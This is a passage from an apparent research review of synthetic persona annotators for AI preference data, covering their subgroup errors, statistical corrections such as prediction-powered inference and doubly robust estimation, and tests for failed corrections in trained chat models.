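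| Group | Average error of the synthetic poll | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 6.6 points | 37 people |
| Independents | 10.4 points | 15 people |
| Republicans | 11.7 points | 12 people |
| Democrats | 13.8 points | 8 people |

If anything, this favors the synthetic poll, because a real sample is more accurate when opinion is lopsided. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error from 6.8 to 6.7 points and had almost no effect on the errors within parties.

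Errors within each party were larger than the overall error because they partly cancelled in the total. Simulated Democrats weren't liberal enough and simulated Republicans weren't conservative enough, whereas other studies found that personas exaggerated partisanship. One possible reason is that Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate regressions, which could produce people with unlikely combinations of the three. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer may also have softened the differences. In an earlier Verasight test with a simpler method and GPT-4o-mini, errors for small groups reached 30 points, and estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average.

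Another test, in the draft paper *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), used 30 policy questions that more than 17,000 Americans had answered in 2021. The paper concludes that models are much less accurate for rare kinds of people, such as Black Republicans. Its figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo support a slightly different conclusion, that the model was bad at simulating Republicans in general and no worse at simulating Black Republicans. The average error was 10.3 points for the whole sample, 29.5 for Republicans in general and 26.9 for the 121 Black Republicans. Among Democrats, race made some difference, with an error of 20.8 points for Black respondents and 16.5 for White ones.

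A common group can therefore still be hard to simulate. GPT-3.5 Turbo is old, but Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model in the same study, had a similar weakness. Its median error was 6.7 points for the whole sample, but 20 for Democrats and 33 for Republicans. A developer who checked only the overall figures would have considered it one of the best models in the study.

Shor and colleagues also found that irrelevant details of the prompt could change the results. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same information about 200 people in 100 different orders. Depending on the question, the highest and lowest estimates of support differed by 6 to 20 points. The usual margin of error for a synthetic sample doesn't include this variation, because a developer normally uses only one order.

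### Groups outside the United States

The errors are at least as large in a Korean study of behaviour. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, had two models each answer as about 8,000 of NVIDIA's Korean personas. They asked whether the personas used services such as generative AI, YouTube and social networks, then compared the answers with a national survey. Errors within demographic groups averaged 14 to 18 points. Using at most 150 personas for each combination of sex and age, instead of up to 600, changed the overall error by no more than 0.2 points. This agrees with Verasight's result on sample size, and Kim and Cho, unlike Verasight, do not sell surveys.

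The two models were wrong about different people. Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to rely on a stereotype about age, while EXAONE, a Korean model, seemed biased toward answering yes. Even excluding teenagers, whom the adult personas couldn't represent properly, Gemini's errors differed between groups by as much as 39.5 points, and EXAONE's by as much as 31.2. With errors this uneven, a synthetic pool could rank two groups in the wrong order even if its average across the population were right.

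In Singapore, accuracy depended on which combination of traits a persona had. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* reports that Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, found that models did better with personas who were young, male, Chinese and Christian, and much worse with Malays aged 35 to 44. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* also used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporeans 30 times each. The simulated respondents appear to have all given the same answer on whether immigration gives poor people a better living, although the real ones were divided. When this happens, the synthetic data contain no differences between groups to estimate, however many personas the developer adds.

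None of these studies measured preferences between chat answers, which are probably less tied to party than political opinions are. The closest evidence is PRISM-X, in which GPT-4o ranked chat models well for the participants as a whole but poorly for individuals. Those results don't establish how accurate GPT-4o would be for small groups.

### Ten annotators or 10,000 personas?

Suppose 80% of a small group prefers the cautious answer, and a developer estimates that share in three ways. Eight of ten real annotators prefer it, which gives an estimate of 80% with a margin of error of about 25 points. Shrinkage gives 59% with a margin of 17 points. Ten thousand personas give 60% with a margin of one point.

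The synthetic estimate looks by far the most reliable, but it is 20 points too low. The ten annotators' estimate happens to be exactly right, but another ten could easily have given 60% or 100%. The developer can see this uncertainty from the margin of error and decide to recruit more people or make no claim about the group, whereas the synthetic estimate's margin does not reflect its 20-point error.

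Shrinkage gives a narrower margin of error than the annotators' answers alone because it relies on an assumption about how much groups differ, and here that assumption is wrong. However, the error shrinks as the pool includes more members of the group. With 400 annotators, the estimate would be 78%, whereas 400,000 personas would still give 60%.

Estimates from real annotators can also have hidden errors if the people who sign up aren't typical of their group. The comparison with random samples in the table above overstates the accuracy of a typical annotator pool, because ten self-selected annotators give a less accurate estimate than ten people chosen at random.

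Synthetic annotators could therefore help where their errors are small. By the same formula, personas with an average error of 3 points would be as useful as a random sample of nearly 180 members of the group, and few preference datasets include that many people from any minority. Personas with an average error of 14 points would be only as useful as a sample of about eight. A developer can't tell how large the error is from the personas' answers alone, and needs judgments from real members of the group to find out.

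## Can real human data correct synthetic annotators?

A developer who collects human judgments to measure the personas' errors can also use those judgments to correct the errors. Combining judgments from a few hundred people with a large synthetic pool can give a better estimate than either alone, though the synthetic part usually adds much less than its size suggests. This correction works on averages. Using human judgments to improve synthetic training data is harder, and there is less evidence about how well it works.

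### Subtracting the personas' error

The basic method is prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023. Suppose personas representing the whole target population choose a cautious answer 70% of the time. The developer asks a random sample of real people from that population to make the same choice, and also creates a persona for each of them. These personas choose caution 68% of the time, but the people themselves do so only 56% of the time. The personas overstate caution by 12 points, so the corrected estimate is

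70% − (68% − 56%) = 58%

The same sum in a different order shows what the personas contribute:

56% + λ × (70% − 68%) = 58%, with λ = 1

The estimate starts from the human answers. The personas' bias towards caution affects both of their figures, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference only suggests that this sample happened to contain slightly too few cautious people. The developer can set λ anywhere from 0, which ignores the personas, to 1, which applies the difference in full.

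How much the hint is worth depends on r, the correlation between each person's answer and their persona's answer. With a very large synthetic pool and the best λ,

effective sample size = n / (1 − r²)

If the personas' answers have a correlation of 0.4 with people's answers, using the personas makes 100 people as informative as 119. Making 100 people as informative as 200 would require a correlation of 0.71. If the personas' answers vary as much as people's and the correlation is below 0.5, using the personas at full strength is worse than ignoring them.

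*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested the correction on three questions from American surveys, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Without correction, the synthetic answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the generation method. With 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ, the error fell to between 3% and 5%.

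The estimates relied almost entirely on the 100 people's answers. The best λ, the weight given to the synthetic answers, averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With synthetic answers added, 100 people were as informative as 101 to 107 people alone on average, and 114 in the best case. With λ fixed at 1, they were only as informative as 57 to 68 people.

The gain was probably modest because people with the same demographic profile eat very differently and the models can't tell them apart, as Gligorić suggests in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, a talk about the study. GPT-4o had similar trouble predicting individual participants' rankings in PRISM-X, so the gain for chat preferences may be just as modest.

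### When the human annotators are unrepresentative

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the personas are as wrong about the annotators as they are about everyone else. Random sampling makes this roughly true, but a paid annotator pool doesn't. Suppose the population is half younger and half older, and the personas are much worse at imitating older people:

| | People choosing caution | Personas choosing caution | Personas' error |
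|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 46% | 50% | 4 points |
| Older | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Whole population | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| Annotator pool, 80% younger | 50.8% | 58% | 7.2 points |

In this pool, the personas appear to be off by only 7.2 points. Subtracting that from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62.8%, which is still almost five points too high.

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, distinguish a sample that contains the wrong people from a model that gives the wrong answers for the right people. Reweighting addresses only the sampling problem. Prediction-powered inference addresses the model's errors but assumes that the sample is representative.

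In the example, the developer can fix both by weighting the annotators by age before measuring the personas' error. This brings the measured error back to 12 points and the estimate to 58%. But if the pool contained no older annotators, the developer would never see the 20-point error. The estimate would be 70% minus 4 points, or 66%, and no weights could improve it.

### The doubly robust estimator

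Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a more general version of this weighted correction. Their estimate of the average rating in the target population is

average of m over the target population + average of a × (y − m) over the human sample

Here y is a person's rating, and m is the prediction of a model trained on the human ratings. The model's inputs are the person's traits, the text and the persona's rating. Because the persona's rating is only one input, the model can learn to give it less weight when it is unreliable.

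The weight a is

a = (how common this kind of person and text is in the target ÷ how common it is in the sample) / probability of completing the rating

The method is a form of inverse-probability weighting, and its weights have two parts. The first corrects for who is in the sample and what they rated. The second corrects for people who drop out, for example because they would rather not read offensive material. Ratings that people didn't complete get a weight of zero.

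An estimator is doubly robust if it works when either the predictions or the weights are good enough. If m is right for every kind of person, the differences y − m average out to zero, so bad weights don't bias the estimate. If the weights are right, the weighted average of y − m estimates m's average error in the target population, and the second term removes that error. When both are somewhat wrong, the estimate's error is roughly the product of their errors. In the table above, the estimate was 4.8 points off when the pool was left unweighted. Halving the personas' errors would have reduced that to 2.4 points.

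The method also relies on ignorability among people with the same recorded traits who rate the same text. Suppose the older annotators are unusual, and only 55% of them choose caution, compared with 70% of older people in general. The personas' error for older people then appears to be 35 points, and the corrected estimate is 50.5%. Weighting the human answers alone would also give 50.5%. Even if the older personas matched older people perfectly, the correction would lower their rate from 70% to 55%, because it assumes that the annotators represent older people accurately.

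### How well does it work?

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on fully simulated data and on data based on PRISM and DICES, the chatbot safety dataset. They made the human sample differ from the target in the mix of people and the kind of conversation. In the PRISM test, for example, the sample contained conversations about controversial subjects, while the target included conversations on any subject. The table shows how often each method's 95% intervals contained the true average, which should be about 0.95 for a valid method.

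| Method | Simulated | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human ratings, unweighted | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Human ratings, weighted | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Recalibrated prediction-powered inference | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Doubly robust, weights from two separate models | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

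The last two rows differ in how they estimate the weights. One estimates the two parts of the ratio separately and divides them, and the other learns the ratio directly. Dividing separate estimates can produce extreme weights, especially when the method has to compare texts as well as people, and learning the ratio directly avoids this. Ordinary weighting had the same difficulty. On PRISM, its average error was 25 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.3 points for the unweighted human ratings. This isn't a fair test of post-stratification, because census weights on a few traits are much easier to estimate.

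The best method's error on PRISM was 0.46 points. Even the unweighted average was close to the truth, so much of the method's advantage comes from giving an accurate margin of error.

The zeros for personas alone are weak evidence about real personas. The researchers made these persona ratings by adding a deliberate bias and some noise to the "human" ratings, so the personas' failure was largely built into the test. In the PRISM test, even the "human" ratings came from GPT-5. The DICES test used real human ratings, but both the sample and the target came from people who had agreed to take part in that study. It therefore couldn't show what happens when people who never sign up have different preferences.

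The researchers also tried real persona ratings from four language models on DICES. Ratings from the best model, GPT-5, had a correlation of only 0.43 with human ratings, yet the doubly robust method had much better coverage than its closest rival, recalibrated prediction-powered inference. This suggests that the method can tolerate mediocre personas.

Tigre and Souto tested what happens when the assumption fails. In their simulations, a similar estimator had little bias when either the predictions or the weights were right, though its 95% intervals sometimes contained the true value only 88% of the time. When people's decision to respond depended on the answers they would have given, the intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time. They found the same contrast when they hid some of the real answers in two existing survey datasets. Their estimator also requires a record of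 everyone invited, including those who declined, which preference datasets rarely provide.

### One correction for every group

A correction that fixes the overall average can make a group's estimate worse. In the example, subtracting 12 points from everyone puts younger people at 38% and older people at 78%. The older group's error falls from 20 points to 8, but the younger group's rises from 4 to 8, because the personas were already fairly accurate for younger people.

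Something similar happened in the diet survey. Krsteski and colleagues measured the error for seven groups before and after applying one overall correction. The error fell for six, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%). A separate correction for each group would avoid this, but would require enough human answers from every group. For a group with ten annotators, the measured error would be about as noisy as the group's own average.

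These methods estimate averages and do not produce corrected labels for training. A developer who learns that 58% of people prefer the cautious answer still doesn't know which of the personas' votes to change. The developer could train on the 58% as a target for that pair of answers, but would need human judgments on each pair or a way to use judgments from similar pairs. The methods are better suited to evaluation, such as estimating which of two finished models the target population would prefer.

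### Where should the human judgments go?

Fine-tuning on human answers can also improve the synthetic annotators themselves. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned two models on 2.9 million answers from more than 400,000 people. The models' errors in predicting new experiments were 26% and 30% lower than GPT-4o's.

When human answers are limited, using more of them to fine-tune the model leaves fewer for correcting its estimates. A developer can't use the same answers for both, because a model predicts the answers it was trained on unusually well, which would make its error look too small. Krsteski and colleagues tried different ways of splitting 1,000 human answers between the two. The estimate was most accurate with 200 answers for fine-tuning and 800 for correction.

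If the goal is a good synthetic annotator rather than a good estimate, they instead recommend fine-tuning directly on the available human answers. This goal is closer to that of a developer who wants training labels, but fine-tuning this way gives up the means of checking how wrong those labels are.

Another approach is to keep most of the synthetic labels and replace the worst ones with human labels. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to choose them, called Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition. It starts with a model's prediction p that a given person prefers answer A. Three other models make the same prediction, and their average is q. The expected benefit of asking the person is

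q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

The benefit is the first model's expected squared error if the average prediction of the other three were correct. If the first model predicts 90% and the others also predict 90%, the benefit is 0.09. If the others predict 40%, it is 0.49, so asking is over five times as useful. The method then multiplies the benefit by a priority, which is higher for people in a group the developer has chosen and for people whose preferences the labels represent poorly.

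The researchers trained models with DPO on four collections of personas, one each for Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. They trained on all synthetic labels, all true labels, or synthetic labels with 20% replaced by true ones. When they used their method to choose which labels to replace, the model recovered 75% to 86% of the difference in predictive accuracy between training on all synthetic and all true labels. When they chose the same number at random, it recovered about 36% to 43%.

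Those percentages are averages over all personas, in a setting that prioritized a chosen group and poorly represented people. For the worst-served tenth, the method recovered 72% to 105%. For the chosen group, it recovered about two thirds to 120%, but this group had at most seven personas in each collection, so its results are noisy.

Even training on all true labels raised the accuracy score by only 1.4 to 1.9 points, to about 85 out of 100. Despite the paper's title, the choice of whom to prioritise hardly affected the trained models. In the two collections where the researchers varied the priorities, no accuracy measure for the training personas changed by more than 0.13 points. Most of the benefit came from asking about comparisons that the first model had probably got wrong.

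A more basic limitation is that the "human" labels in this training experiment did not come from people. The true labels came from a dataset in which a language model decided what each persona would prefer. Other language models might be unusually good at spotting errors in such labels.

The method also chose useful questions for real survey respondents. For people in the American Midwest, getting their real answers to 20% of the questions raised the accuracy of the combined labels from 42.7 to 58.4, compared with 54.3 when the questions were chosen at random. But the researchers didn't train a model on these data, so it is unclear whether the improvement would carry over to a trained model.

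### Mixing real and synthetic labels

In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) tried adding synthetic labels to real ones. Their model, DEM-MoE, predicts how an individual will rate a text. It contains several small networks and uses different ones depending on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics, so different networks can specialise in different groups.

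They combined the labels in three ways. One was to train on synthetic labels first and real ones afterwards, and another was to mix them equally. In the third, each real label had a weight of 1 and each synthetic label had a weight of

w = A / (T × P)

A is higher when the synthetic ratings agree better with human ones. T is the average error for people with similar demographics, and P is how common those people are in the data. If two groups have the same error but one is a tenth as common, the rarer group's synthetic labels get ten times the weight. This helps rare groups only if the developer can estimate their error accurately, which is hardest when there are few real ratings to compare with.

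No combination worked on every task. Synthetic labels improved predictions of offensiveness and chatbot safety, made little difference to predictions of email politeness, and didn't help predict ratings of how doctors talked to patients. Xu and colleagues think synthetic labels help most when annotators disagree a lot, except on highly personal subjects.

Differences in the personas' accuracy could also explain the results, and more simply. The best personas were more accurate than always guessing the average rating for offensiveness and safety, but less accurate for politeness and doctors. If this is the explanation, a developer could make the same comparison on a small human sample before adding synthetic labels.

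The experiment provides little evidence about groups that are missing altogether. In these four datasets, 85% to 92% of the annotators appeared in both the training and the test data, so the model mostly had to predict new ratings by people whose other ratings it was trained on. The experiment also involved predicting ratings, not training a chat model.

### Building preference pairs from surveys

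A developer can also start from human data that are already representative. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used the Integrated Values Survey, which has nationally representative samples from 92 countries. The researchers selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries to match that country's mix of sex, age and education.

A language model received each respondent's demographics and their answers to a group of related questions, such as which qualities matter in children. It then wrote a realistic request for advice, one answer that fit the respondent's values and one that conflicted with them. This produced about 500,000 synthetic preference pairs.

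The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B for each of five countries. They had the models respond to 900 dilemmas and compared the values in the responses with those reported in a separate study of each country's culture. Training reduced the average difference by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. In another test for India with equal amounts of data, preference pairs based on survey answers reduced the difference by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for pairs based on invented personas. Real answers therefore seem to contribute something that a persona description lacks.

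People noticed the difference too, at least in some countries. Evaluators in India and Japan chose the trained model's responses as more typical of their country's values about 70% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could be due to chance. The researchers showed the evaluators only the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so the difference would be harder to notice in everyday use.

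PLURAL largely solves the problem of who is in the sample, but none of its respondents judged a chat answer. The language model had to infer what someone who values obedience in children would want from a chat model, and that person might still prefer balanced advice. In PRISM, the qualities people said they wanted from a model barely predicted how they rated its answers. The evaluators did not test these inferences, because they judged which response was typical of their country, not which one they would rather receive.

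After DPO training, the models preserved only about 18% of the variation between the five countries' real profiles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers preserved 30%, so part of the loss came from DPO rather than the data.

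## How would a failed correction show up in the trained model?

Agarwal and colleagues could see that DPO had erased most of the variation between countries only because they compared the models with each country's own profile. The models had improved on average. Most failed corrections would be just as easy to miss, because the loss still falls during training and the model still becomes more helpful. Even badly weighted preference data contain a lot of information about what people generally like.

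The table describes four failures. Researchers have measured some of the expected behaviour in language models, and the rest is an inference from how training works.

| Failure | Expected behaviour | Test that would reveal it | Usual test that would miss it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on traits that don't matter | Same answers as the unweighted model | Comparison with an unweighted model | Comparison with the model before preference training | Partly observed |
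| Very large weights on a few people | Their quirks appear in answers meant for the whole group | Judgments by new members of the group | New judgments by the same people | Inferred |
| One reward averaged over everyone | Confident majority answers to contested questions | Repeated answers, compared with the spread of human opinion | Overall win rate | Follows from the training formula; similar patterns observed |
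| Labels from personas | Stereotyped, uniform or flattering answers once a user reveals a group identity | Same question with the identity hidden, then revealed in several ways | Tests that never mention identity | Observed with persona prompts; inferred for training |

### When the weights change nothing

Suppose a developer weights annotators by region, but region is unrelated to what people want from a chat model. The weighted model will behave like the unweighted one, apart from some extra noise. It will still be much better than the model was before preference training, so the developer could easily credit the weights with that improvement.

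An absence of change can have other causes. The effect of the weights may have faded during training, or the test may be insensitive, like the F1 score that hardly moved in the PAIR experiment. One useful check requires no training, which is to calculate the weighted and unweighted vote on each pair of answers. In the medical example, weighting reversed the result. If the weights barely move any votes, they can't do much to the model. If they move many votes and the model stays the same, the fault is in the training or the test. (PRISM mostly has one judge per prompt, so there the developer would have to compare something broader, such as how much longer the preferred answers are with and without weights.)

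If the weighted model behaves differently from the unweighted one, the difference could still be due to chance, since two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models. A good control is to shuffle the weights among annotators and train again. The shuffled weights reduce precision by the same amount but are no longer linked to the annotators' traits. If the real weights change the model no more than the shuffled ones do, weighting by those traits had no detectable effect.

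The test also has to measure the right quality. When Ali and colleagues trained models on different groups' ratings, using women's toxicity ratings instead of men's made answers slightly less toxic but had no detectable effect on emotional awareness. The raters' politics and race affected emotional awareness but not toxicity. A developer who measured only one of these qualities could wrongly conclude that a group's ratings made no difference.

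Even a real change can be hard to interpret. Black participants rated answers 44% higher for emotional awareness than White participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps generous raters approve of answers that stricter raters would reject, which leaves the model with less to improve. But the scores came from GPT-4o-mini rather than Black users, so they could be low even if the correction succeeded.

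### When a few people stand in for a group

Heavy weights make a model depend on the tastes of a few individuals, especially in answers about subjects that only they raise. Suppose ten annotators represent a religious minority, and two of them wrote most of the prompts about their faith. If those two like long quotations from scripture, the model may learn to give long quotations to everyone who mentions that faith.

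This is an inference, because no study described here traces an individual's quirks through to a chat model. The closest evidence comes from Verhoeven and colleagues, whose reward models could learn the judgments of less educated annotators without predicting what similar people would choose.

A developer who splits the data at random will miss the problem, because the same people's judgments end up in both the training and test sets, so learning their quirks raises the model's score. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting PRISM by person, with 85% of participants for training and 15% for testing. It fine-tunes a separate reward model for each of seven countries, then tests each model on all of its country's preferences and on the distinctive ones, where participants disagreed with a general-purpose reward model.

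Their method trains only on distinctive pairs and gives less weight to the strongest disagreements:

weight = e^(−gap/β)

The gap is how much higher the general model scores the person's rejected answer than the chosen one, and β controls how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows. With β at 1, a gap of two gives a weight of 0.14. The table shows the share of pairs each version ordered correctly, averaged over the seven countries.

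| Training data | All preferences | Distinctive preferences |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Distinctive pairs only, equal weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Distinctive pairs only, less weight on strong disagreements | 62.7% | 40.6% |

Training only on distinctive pairs made the reward model worse than chance overall, despite its strong result in the last column. The weighted version looks like a good compromise, although its advantage on all preferences is only 0.6 points. A version with tuned settings reached 63.4% on all preferences but only 28.7% on distinctive ones, where it lost nearly all of its advantage.

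These differences are also uncertain. PRISM has few participants from most countries, so 15% of one country's participants is probably a handful of people. The weights also involve the same trade-off as shrinkage, because some strong disagreements are annotators' mistakes, as Oh and colleagues point out, but others may be what makes a group unusual.

### Confident answers to contested questions

In the earlier example about grief, correctly weighted judgments favoured the secular answer by 64% to 36%, but the trained model wrote the religious one only 0.3% of the time. An overall win rate rewards this behaviour. If the model always gives the secular answer, a randomly chosen person gets the answer they prefer 64% of the time. If it gives the two answers in the same proportions as people prefer them, that falls to

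0.64² + 0.36² = 54%

A developer who chooses between the two models by win rate will choose the one that never gives the religious answer. To notice the problem, the developer has to ask the same question many times and compare the mix of answers with the mix of human preferences.

Existing chat models lean towards some populations' views. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compares models' answers to 245 survey questions, before and after chat training, with the answers of people in seven countries. Before chat training, Llama 2 agreed with Nigerians 2.5 percentage points more than with Americans. Afterwards, it agreed with Nigerians 3.5 points less than with Americans. All the chat models in the study moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to opinion in Germany or Australia.

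This can't be attributed to averaging alone, or to an unrepresentative pool of human annotators. Three of the four chat models learned from GPT-4's preferences, and Meta has not published the human preference data for the fourth.

### Gaps that an overall score hides

The same study found a failure that would have looked like progress in an overall score. Models had to guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one person gives clues to it. The speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian, and all spoke English. Before chat training, the models guessed about equally badly for all three groups, with a gap in accuracy of about one percentage point. Afterwards, the gap was as large as 17.1 points. In one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 29.3 points for American speakers, 20.3 for Nigerian speakers and 15.2 for Indian speakers.

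Most of that gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example answers, before any preference training. A gap between groups in the finished model therefore does not by itself show that the preference weights failed. The developer has to test the model before and after the preference stage.

The chat model also needs to be tested, not just the reward model. Ryan and colleagues used the Starling reward model to score countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which has the best flag. The resulting ranking was close to Americans' opinions of other countries in a 2023 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But the chat model trained with it hardly reflected that ranking, and its answers mostly stayed like those of its base model, probably because such questions rarely came up in preference training. A correction to the reward model could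 fail to reach the chat model in the same way.

A reward model's accuracy can depend on how people write, as well as who they are. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons from a standard benchmark, then tested them again after using software to convert the prompts and answers to African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

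The reward models also scored mainstream English higher than AAL, even in reply to AAL prompts. That may be partly because the converted text was unnatural. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, six reward models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no clear difference. It is also unclear whether AAL speakers want a chatbot to use AAL, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated one that did as less trustworthy.

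The fall in accuracy is the stronger finding, and population weights might not fix it. If Black annotators mostly judge answers written in mainstream English, giving their judgments more weight adds almost no AAL to the training data. The problem also wouldn't show up on the usual benchmark, because that benchmark is almost entirely in mainstream English.

### When a user reveals a group identity

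A model trained on personas' judgments might learn to treat everyone in a group alike. It could behave normally until a user mentions being a retired farmer or a Muslim, then switch to the kind of answers labeled as preferred for that group's personas. The evidence comes from models given a persona or user profile in the prompt, so the same effect from training on persona labels is only an inference.

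*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers with the respondents' own. Profiles made the answers more accurate for five of the models, but also more uniform. In 81% of cases, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers than the respondent's own answers were. If another real member of the group had answered instead of the model, this figure would be about 50%.

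Some of this uniformity is reasonable, because anyone who knows only a person's demographics will make the smallest errors by guessing what is typical for the group. But using such guesses as preference labels is harmful because it makes the group appear to agree on everything. When GPT-5.1 was given a simulated conversation with the user instead of a profile, its answers became much less uniform, but they matched the individual slightly less well than when it had no information about the user.

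Stereotypes also appear in what personas write. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models described themselves as members of a group. Their Black personas often emphasised resilience, and their non-White personas in general often defined themselves by heritage or culture.

Flattery is harder to interpret because either synthetic or real data could cause it. In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o's simulated users were far more flattering than real people, so training on synthetic conversations might make a model flattering too. Training on real people's preferences also made models more flattering, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people rewarded them for it. To find out whether personas caused the flattery, a developer needs to compare the model with one trained on real judgments from the same group.

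Whether a failure shows up may also depend on how the user reveals an identity. Tonneau (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, found that different cues for the same group, such as a name, changed answers in ways that only partly overlapped, and that even the direction of the differences between groups could depend on the cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that names and model-written conversation histories shifted accuracy most from its usual level, and that cues in the user's message had a stronger effect than those in the system prompt. A developer who tests only "I am a Black woman" could therefore miss a failure that a name or an earlier conversation would trigger.

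### Side effects when the user reveals nothing

Group-specific training can also change how a model treats people whose identity it doesn't know. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) adapted four small open models to 13 American groups, such as Republicans, women and people on low incomes. Their three methods were a persona prompt, supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They built the training pairs from real survey answers, and the preferred reply in each pair argued for the group's most common answer.

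After DPO, every group's model picked that group's most common answer more often on new questions. To check whether the models had learned each group's own views, the researchers looked at questions on which groups differed. Before training, the models matched the target group's answer and another group's answer 29.1% of the time each. After DPO, they matched the target group's 40.6% of the time and the other group's 28.0%. If the models had simply moved towards popular opinions, both figures would have risen.

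Training helped some groups more than others, even though the groups being compared had the same amount of training data. The models already fitted Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. The models fitted women worse than men before training but better afterwards, because the improvement for women was about three times as large.

The researchers then measured seven kinds of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, using questions that revealed nothing about the user's identity. In one test, the models replied to 200 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' views generally became more affirming towards these people, while models trained on Republicans' views became less so. But the models trained on Democrats' views were less likely to accept the poster's account of events, and abandoned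 fewer correct answers when a user challenged them.

An overall sycophancy score hides much of this because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Nine of the 52 DPO models would have appeared essentially unchanged on such a score, even though each had moved by more than a standard deviation on at least one of the seven measures. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the changes may reflect opinions the models absorbed, such as views on family obligations, rather than increased sycophancy. They also trained each model only once, so some differences between groups could be due to chance.

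### When synthetic annotators also judge the result

Asking personas whether the trained model suits their group can hide any of these failures. Take the earlier example in which 70% of older people prefer caution but older personas choose it 90% of the time. A developer trains a model to match the personas, then asks personas to evaluate it. The error in the evaluation is

(H + e_train) − (H + e_judge) = e_train − e_judge

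where H is the true share, e_train is the error of the personas that supplied the labels, and e_judge is the error of those that evaluate the model. If the same personas do both jobs, the errors cancel and the model gets a perfect score, although it is 20 points too cautious. A judge from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes. If it overstates older people's caution by 15 points, the model will appear to be off by 5.

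Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained small models to imitate the answers of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had those larger models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the model trained on its own answers. Their average bias score was 23.6%, as it would be if each judge gave its own imitator about 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that imitator 38%. The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero. Because the score captures only disagreement between judges, this could mean that neither favoured its own imitator or that the two have similar preferences.

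The bias was much smaller, at 5.2%, when the larger models supplied preferences for DPO, which is closer to what synthetic annotators do. The bias tended to be larger on subjective questions, such as those about writing, than on mathematics, so a related judge may be least reliable on contested subjects.

On comparisons that people had also judged, GPT-4 as a judge wrongly favoured related models 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly favoured others. Telling it in the prompt to avoid this bias didn't help (the gap was 18.3 points), but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

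The lottery experiment used GPT-5.2 as its only judge, but it is a milder case because people made the training judgments and the errors can't simply cancel.

### What a sound test would need

The judges should be members of the group who supplied no training data. If they come from the same platform as the annotators, they can expose individual annotators' quirks but not self-selection, because they will share whatever made the annotators sign up. To detect self-selection, the developer needs at least a few randomly sampled judges. The prompts should also cover the group's own subjects and reflect how its members write.

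The judges should compare the corrected model with an unweighted one, without knowing which is which. Both models need the same data and amount of training, because an improvement over the original model may not come from the correction. In *PRISM-X*, most of the personalised model's advantage over the original also appeared in the model trained on everyone's pooled preferences.

Results for each group need a margin of error based mainly on the number of people, not the number of judgments. With n people who each make m comparisons, the effective number of independent judgments is

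n × m / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

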